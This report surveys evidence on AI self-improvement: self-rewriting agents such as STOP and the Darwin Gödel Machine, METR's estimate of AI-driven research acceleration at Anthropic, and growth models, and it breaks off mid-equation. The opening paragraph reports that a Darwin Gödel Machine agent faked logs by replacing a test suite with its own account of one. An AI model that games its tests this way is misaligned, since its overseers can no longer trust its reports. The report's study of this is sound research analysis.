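Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by strength, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluators are strongest, and trace several typical failures to loops that rely on weak ones. One is the *self-confirming loop*, in which a system keeps approving its own mistakes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fake logs fit this description, since the agent had replaced a test suite with its own account of one.

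Good evidence supports putting self-assessment at the bottom of the order. The survey cites a well-known result by Huang and colleagues that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers can get worse when they try. In a study of literary translation with nine models, repeated revision mostly improved fluency and style and did much less for accuracy. The survey also finds that almost all new systems that revise their own output now rely on external criticism, such as the results of running code or looking up a source. Self-assessment still has some value when the model checks explicit requirements, which suggests that what is checked matters as well as who checks it.

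The general claim is hard to test because researchers need a good evaluator to demonstrate that a system has improved, so demonstrated improvement would be concentrated where evaluators are good even if real improvement were not. Mathematics and programming also have cheap, fast trials and a great deal of training data, any of which could explain the success of self-improvement there. These causes are hard to separate using the survey. Its 1,250 papers are a sample weighted towards recent work, and a single person checked the automatic classification. It also covers only what companies choose to publish about their own systems.

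Individual cases suggest that the kind of evaluator matters less than how much of the goal it covers. Running a program against tests gives more objective evidence than asking a model for its opinion, but a table of stored answers scored higher than a working compiler on SpecBench's visible tests. A reader could have corrected that ranking by opening the file, even though a reader's judgment has no formal guarantee of soundness.

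The claim also has a problem at the top of the order. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the strongest evaluator of any self-improving design, because it requires a formal proof for each rewrite, but nobody has built a practical one. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² replaced the proof with test scores, and both found rewrites that raised their performance. Their evaluators made mistakes but could score any rewrite that ran, whereas a proof checker can't evaluate a rewrite if nobody can write the proof.

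## Can AI systems improve themselves yet?

AI systems can already rewrite the code around a language model and perform better as a result. In one experiment, the rewritten system also became better at producing further improvements. But nobody has shown a long sequence of systems in which each one makes the next improvement with less work, and in the best-known experiments the language model itself never changes. How much evidence each experiment provides about recursive self-improvement depends on what the system may edit and who judges the result.

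### A program that rewrites itself

An early case is the Self-Taught Optimizer. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. A user gives it some code and a way to score that code. The improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, it can work on itself:

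Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here Iₜ is the improver after round *t*, and L is the language model, which stays the same throughout. The function û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on sample tasks.

In the main experiment, the sample task was to learn a hidden rule from examples. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether certain secret positions contained an odd number of ones, and some labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance on new examples rose over the first few rounds. It fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, perhaps because a bad rewrite becomes the program that does the next rewriting.

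GPT-4's rewrites used standard search methods, such as genetic algorithms, and some scaffolding techniques published after its training data ended. The researchers tried one improved improver on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. It scored 75.1 per cent against the original's 21.2 on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only 22.1 against 20.6 on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

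The experiment doesn't show that later improvements became easier. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself. They also say their method is "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model doesn't change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a complete coding agent, and accepts test results instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine required. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the first agent only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then ran for 80 iterations.

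1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more on SWE-bench, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
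5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children).

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents the system hasn't tried much. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more than twice as likely to choose it.

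The researchers used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent raised the score on SWE-bench from 20 to 50 per cent, and on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Its improvements included replacing a single passage of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

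Control runs show where the gains came from. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 tasks that the system used during its search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
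| Archive, but the parent is always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On SWE-bench, the score rose 30 points with the full system and 19 points when the starting agent made every edit. Most of the gain therefore came from an ordinary search for better code, and self-improvement added the other 11 points. Self-improvement's share may be even smaller, because the full run cost about $22,000 and each of the first two controls about $10,000. The researchers repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with consistent results, but the SWE-bench figure comes from a single run.

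The run without an archive is a weak baseline because it accepts a child that works even if it is worse than its parent. The last row is a fairer test of whether keeping weaker agents available for further editing helps. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, and a search that edited only its current best agent would have abandoned them.

The closest evidence that improvement became easier is that more of the edits produced agents that could still edit code. In the full system, about 41 of the 80 edited agents could do so, compared with about 26 of 80 when the starting agent made every edit. This suggests that the improved agents changed their own code more reliably, but it doesn't show that successive gains of a given size took less work.

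Some improvements also helped other models. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. But when they replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the agent evolved on Polyglot, it scored 36.8 per cent on that benchmark, only slightly more than the starting agent's 35.6 per cent.

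The system could not edit its archive rules, the formula for choosing parents, the benchmark, or the step in which o1 diagnosed failures. It also relied on the assumption that better coding agents are better at improving themselves.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's benchmark score predicts its descendants' success, and found only a weak relationship. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's score and the best result among its descendants was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

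The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by the results of the whole family. For an agent and all its descendants together, it calculates

family score = tests passed ÷ tests attempted.

Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests, but its descendants pass only 8 of 40. Together they pass 14 of 50, a family score of 28 per cent. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its descendants pass 24 of 40, which gives a family score of 56 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rate A higher, while the new method would rate B higher.

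The family score predicted later success better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. These correlations are weighted toward agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the family score's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41.

Both systems started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 tasks, and each could run 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing is more impressive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, although some of the saving came from running edits and tests in parallel. In a larger experiment on all 500 tasks, with a stronger starting agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

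Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true value of every family could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters, so it would not cover an agent whose mistakes have lasting effects. The actual system can only estimate a family's value, and for an agent without descendants the estimate is just that agent's own test results. People improved the rule for choosing parents, since the agents still could not edit it.

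### Improving the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can treat coding skill as a stand-in for the ability to improve itself because editing an agent is a coding task. This doesn't work for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems would not make it better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) tried to remove this limitation by letting the system edit its improvement procedure directly.

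A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work, and the *meta agent* reads earlier results and can rewrite any of the program's code, including its own. The language model, the tasks and the evaluation stay fixed, and so does the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

In one set of runs, hyperagents learned both to predict whether a conference would accept a paper and to write reward functions for a simulated robot. Their score on the paper task rose from 0 to 0.71, above the 0.63 of an existing hand-built reviewer. The starting score of 0 is a little misleading, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The robot score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the original meta agent did all the rewriting, the scores reached only 0 on the paper task and 0.21 on the robot task. A version of the older Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted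 to these tasks by hand did about as well as the hyperagents, with no statistically significant difference on either task.

Some of the changes look like the habits of a careful researcher. One hyperagent added a program to track results across generations and a memory to store what it had learned. A stored note recorded that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two.

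The most important experiment tested whether a meta agent that had improved on tasks involving papers and robots was also better at improving an agent for an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Human experts' grades were the standard. The researchers froze the meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. They also transferred each of its two parts alone to separate their effects.

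| What the new run inherited | Typical gain in score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

This result is the best evidence from these experiments for premise 4 of the argument for self-improvement, that the successor is better at making improvements. Nearly all the benefit came from the improved procedure, and the benefit carried over to a job the system had never practised. The result also appears to pass Sunehag's test for recursive gain, since the new procedure achieved in 50 attempts what the old one could not. But the old procedure was easy to beat. The first grader scored zero because it, too, used the wrong format, and the old procedure typically failed to fix even that in 50 attempts.

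A longer test gave a weaker result. The researchers ran the full system for 200 attempts and let the meta agent keep changing. Runs that inherited an improved hyperagent reached 0.64 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant. The inherited hyperagent probably saved time at the start without raising the level the system eventually reached. If improvements were compounding strongly, the runs with a head start should have pulled further ahead. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

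### A research agent that rewrites research agents

Weco's AIDE² modifies an agent that does AI research, which is closer to the kind of self-improvement that Good had in mind. This inner agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle, within a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a new version only if it does better on hidden tests. Neither agent can change its language model.

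In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them beat the previous best. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of Weco's human-built agent. That human-built agent was itself the outer agent, so the run relied on the two years of work behind it rather than replacing them. Repeat runs produced two shorter sequences of improvement, which suggests that the result was not a fluke.

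The first inner agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into every prompt. The final one divides its attempts among five styles of solution, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best solution so far using a different style. Its prompts contain short summaries, which made them up to about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts. The final agent also picked up some useless code, including a rule meant to guard against lucky scores that never changed which solution the agent selected in the researchers' tests.

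The improvements carried over to four outside benchmarks, where the final agent matched or beat the human-built one. Some of the largest gains were on a task to make a weather simulation's forecasts more accurate, a kind of problem absent from the tasks used to select rewrites. However, an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks.

To find out whether improved agents are better at making improvements, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an *ignition test*. The main run could not show this, because its outer agent stayed the same throughout. In the test, they had the version from step 47 rewrite a copy of itself, and compared it with the human-built agent doing the same job. Each agent ran three times for 50 steps.

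The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one. Halving the number of steps would be a substantial recursive gain if it held up, but with only three runs each and large differences between runs, the researchers call the result inconclusive. A better test would be expensive, because every step involves running a whole research agent on many tasks.

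### Recursive's first results

Socher's company, Recursive, had its system work on other programs instead of its own code. The team chose three tasks with clear measurements, little random variation and evaluators it could protect against reward hacking.

| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat: train the best small model in five minutes | Bits per byte, lower is better | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
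| NanoGPT speedrun: train a small model to a set standard | Seconds, lower is better | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench: write 235 fast kernels for AI chips | Score, higher is better | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, since a model that predicts better needs fewer bits to record each byte. Dozens of people and hundreds of AI agents had worked on the NanoChat task before Recursive's system improved the result in a day or two. A model with the new design reaches the earlier standard about 1.3 times as fast.

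The system changed the model's design as well as its settings. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system added tables of learned features for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and let the model learn how much to use them. This helps the model recognise common phrases with little extra computation. The idea builds on existing techniques, so it is more a useful piece of engineering than a new principle.

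The speedrun gain is under 3 per cent, but 83 record-setting human contributions had already made the easier improvements. Socher says the gain is similar to or larger than those from recent human contributions, though the official timing was still pending when he presented the results. On the kernel task, a score of 1.0 is the estimated best the hardware could do, so the system closed 18 per cent of the remaining gap.

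Socher calls this automated research rather than full RSI, which seems right. A language model that trains in five minutes is far too weak to run the research system, so improving that model doesn't make the system better at research. Faster kernels could make a research system cheaper to run, but none of the three results includes a test of whether that led to further discoveries.

### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

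The experiments look more alike when set side by side. In every one, people chose the tasks and the standard of success.

| System | What it may edit | What stays fixed | Who or what judges | Do later improvements get easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | Model, tasks, scoring | Average score on sample tasks | Not measured |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, diagnosis, choice of parents, benchmark | Programming tests | More edits work, but nobody measured the effort per gain |
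| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, choice of parents, benchmark | Programming tests, pooled across a family | Not measured |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the improvement procedure | Model, tasks, evaluation, usually choice of parents | Scores on each task | Yes in a short transfer test, unclear in a longer one |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | Both models, outer agent, tasks | Hidden test scores | Inconclusive |
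| Recursive's system | Other models' training code, and kernels | The tasks and their measures | Benchmarks, with human checks | Not measured |

The first five systems edit a scaffold. A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent can read all of it, change one line and test the result within hours. The model's *weights* are billions of numbers that nobody can read this way, and changing them usefully takes a training run.

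This restriction matters more in some cases than in others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's search raised its agent's score from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent on programming tasks that the search had not used. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the stronger GPT-5 then raised the score to 47.8 per cent, a larger gain than the search had produced. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, a newer model did not help the starting agent, which needed a better scaffold to benefit from it.

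The AI company Prime Intellect also found large differences between models when it had them attempt a related NanoGPT speedrun without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than the rest at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. A scaffold can help a model use its abilities, but it probably can't supply much of the judgement that separates those models, so the gains from improving the scaffold alone are likely to run out.

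Models can also help change their own weights. A survey by Chen and colleagues counts 340 papers on systems that generate training data, rewards or other signals for themselves and then train on them. The improvements last because they are stored in the weights, but they depend on the quality of the signals. Repeated training on a model's own output can make later models less capable and their output less varied. Nearly all the work in the survey improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and people audit the results.

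In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its underlying ability to improve. They argue that to modify itself completely, a system would need an adequate description of its own workings, including its weights, and the authority to change them. This is a reasonable requirement for complete self-modification, but a system may be able to improve itself without meeting it. AI laboratories regularly improve models whose weights they can't interpret, by changing the training and testing the results, and an AI system could do the same.

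In the missing experiment, a model would design and train its successor, and researchers would check whether that successor needs less work to design and train the next model. The scaffold experiments cost much less, but AIDE²'s ignition test was still too expensive to repeat often enough for a clear answer. Each repetition with a frontier model would require another full training run.

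## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and AI's help with the research is probably the main reason. Frontier training runs cost too much for a controlled experiment, so the best evidence comes from comparing one company's progress over time. Its engineers' code output and the speed of some individual tasks have risen far more than twofold, but neither measures progress. Tests of whether AI systems can choose worthwhile research give mixed results.

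### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports their conclusions. The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

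The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since.

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
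| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 |

By the main estimate, one year now brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method, which matters more here because some reasonable choices of method make the acceleration almost disappear. The figure is lower with all developers included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

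It is also unclear whether progress became faster or just jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. METR could also see scores for unreleased models, which don't fit that pattern. But a jump may still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data quite well.

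METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and they think other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, Anthropic without AI would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So far the speed-up comes mainly from people working with AI, which is not recursive self-improvement under definitions that require full autonomy.

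Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

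METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to Anthropic. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

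Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both estimates rely on the company's data. Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer register further gains.

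In September 2026, OpenAI described how research was speeding up inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result is consistent with what both companies have been saying. Some outside forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports much larger numbers. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

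Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Tests catch only some quality problems. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench.

Coding eight times as fast would not make an engineer eight times as productive, even if the code were perfect. If coding used to fill half of the working week, the same work would now take 56 per cent of a week, because the other half takes as long as before. The engineer would be only 1.8 times as fast overall. Anthropic has already run into this limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, because its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Still, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's notes that,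 under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher can do.

Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the figure were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in return for having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings. The author thought this indifference very unlikely.

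There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 20 per cent longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them.

That result is now out of date, but the same method no longer works well enough to produce a new one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trial needs people to do some tasks without AI, and many developers now refuse to take part on those terms. Those who refuse probably benefit most from AI, so the trial would understate the speed-up. Measuring the time spent on a task has also become unreliable, because some developers run several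 agents at once.

Anthropic avoids these difficulties in one test by giving the whole task to the model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is a large gain on a well-defined task, but the starting code had a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic cautions against reading the 52-times figure as a speed-up of real training, where engineers have already made many of the easy changes.

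### Why faster work brings smaller gains in progress

A 52-fold gain on one task and a twofold gain in overall progress can both be right. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why by comparing research to an orchard where people and robots pick apples. The robots are cheap and quick but can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach everything. The share of apples left on the trees is

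λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the share of apples that the AI agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and AI agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term counts the low apples, which humans and AI agents can both pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only humans can pick.

Suppose there are 100 apples and the robots can reach 60 of them. For every $1,000 spent, people find apples at a rate of 0.1 and robots at a rate of 1.

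| Money spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 38 |
| $3,000 | 26 | 57 |
| $10,000 | 63 | 60 |
| $20,000 | 86 | 60 |

The robots start well ahead but stop at 60 apples, and people overtake them once spending passes about $9,200. With $10,000, the best plan is to spend about $2,600 on robots and the rest on people, which yields 79 apples.

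In this orchard, robots search the lower branches ten times as fast as people do. The first $1,000 spent on them buys about four times as many apples. But using them raises the total harvest from 63 to 79, or by about a quarter. The amount of code a company writes is closest to search speed, because it measures activity. Anthropic's training test is closer to the first $1,000, because most of the easy improvements to its starting code hadn't been made yet. METR tried to measure something like the increase in the total harvest.

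The apple-picking model also explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the benefit. After robots have used $3,000, another $3,000 finds only three more apples. A new AI model that can reach higher collects the apples newly within reach, then stalls too. Each release therefore brings a one-time jump, after which people continue at their old proportional rate. If releases are frequent, these jumps could look like smooth acceleration in a chart like METR's.

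Public competitions provide some support for this account. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on training a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, and about 20 of them together made training to a set standard roughly 11 per cent faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Recursive later entered, Cunningham and Shetty describe two contributions from AI systems that gained about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent by making standard operations more efficient. Muon, a training method that people invented while working on the speedrun, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that by March 2026 an agent could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before it got stuck.

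The comparison with Muon is a little unfair to the agents, since Muon dates from 2024, when the speedrun had far more room for improvement. The orchard model also leaves out some ways AI helps. Its robots pick apples by themselves and never make the people faster, whereas most Anthropic staff use AI for their own work. A human discovery can also create new easy improvements for agents to find, which the equation leaves out. Real gains could therefore be larger and last longer than the model suggests.

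### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Conversely, if overall progress has doubled, researchers' work must have sped up by much more, because AI progress also depends on computing. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

The first step is to separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of training compute. Suppose each used to contribute 10 points to a yearly gain of 20. If the gain doubles to 40 while compute still contributes 10, algorithms must contribute 30, three times as much as before. Cotra thinks two to three times is reasonable, given the uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's part in it.

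The second step separates labour from experiments, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where both matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. Tripling that progress with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. Under the same assumptions, other values in the range of METR's estimate give very different answers.

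| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra raises her own estimate of the speedup to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each later advance takes more work. She compares this speedup to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

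Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The agreement is weak evidence, because such self-reports have been unreliable before and the calculation can produce almost any figure between 3 and 25. The result also depends on labour's weight in the formula. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, an overall speed-up of 1.9 times would require only 4.4 times as much labour. But any of these figures would mean that AI helps researchers much more than the twofold headline figure suggests.

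### Can AI systems choose good research?

AI already writes code and runs experiments well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The parts of research that remain hard for AI are largely matters of judgement, such as deciding which experiment to run next and which results to believe.

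Anthropic tested whether AI models could choose the next step in real research better than the researchers did. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher using Claude had taken what turned out to be a detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

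The test used only moments when the person had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, which also shows that it didn't simply favour other Claude models. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments.

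Anthropic got a more impressive result by giving a team of Claude agents a whole project, which was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

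Outside tests have given different results. In a July 2026 preprint, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents a budget of $3,000 for open-ended AI research, and the agents did poorly. But in October, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

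In November, the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a result from July could be out of date by October. Timing can't explain Epoch's result, which is the most recent of the three.

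The tests' different definitions of success explain more of the difference between their results. *TasteVal* measures efficiency as a ratio, so a model can beat the experts by reaching a given result with fewer experiments, even if neither would produce work worth publishing. Epoch asked whether finished work was good enough to use, so one serious flaw can make a mostly sound report unusable. If a project needs ten good decisions and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, only about 60 per cent of its projects will contain no mistake. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in Epoch's grading but fell short on every task.

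The people in the comparison also differ. The experts in *TasteVal* were recruited for the tasks, whereas Epoch's employees know what their organisation wants and have practised producing it. A model needs some of this unwritten knowledge to do the employees' jobs, but not to choose the next experiment on a task someone has already set up.

Benchmark scores can hide such differences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's benchmark index, yet it scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own work. METR's main estimate also relies on a benchmark index. Lorica notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast on such tasks while their ability to judge which research is worth doing improves at a different rate.

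## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fade?

Self-improvement keeps speeding up if each gain in AI speeds up research more than using up the easy ideas slows it down. If the gain is smaller than that, progress may still be fast for years, but it fades unless people keep adding researchers, money or chips. Economists have an equation for this balance, and most recent work tries to estimate its values. So far, some estimates imply that progress would keep speeding up, and others imply that it would fade.

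### The basic growth model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the next two doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. This endless series adds up to eight months, at which point efficiency would be infinite.

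The general version comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β.

A is software efficiency, or how much useful work a given amount of computing does. Its growth rate is expressed as a percentage, such as 50 per cent a year. E is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 when extra researchers get in one another's way. With λ at 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5 and effort unchanged, doubling efficiency cuts the growth rate to 71 per cent of what it was.

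Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

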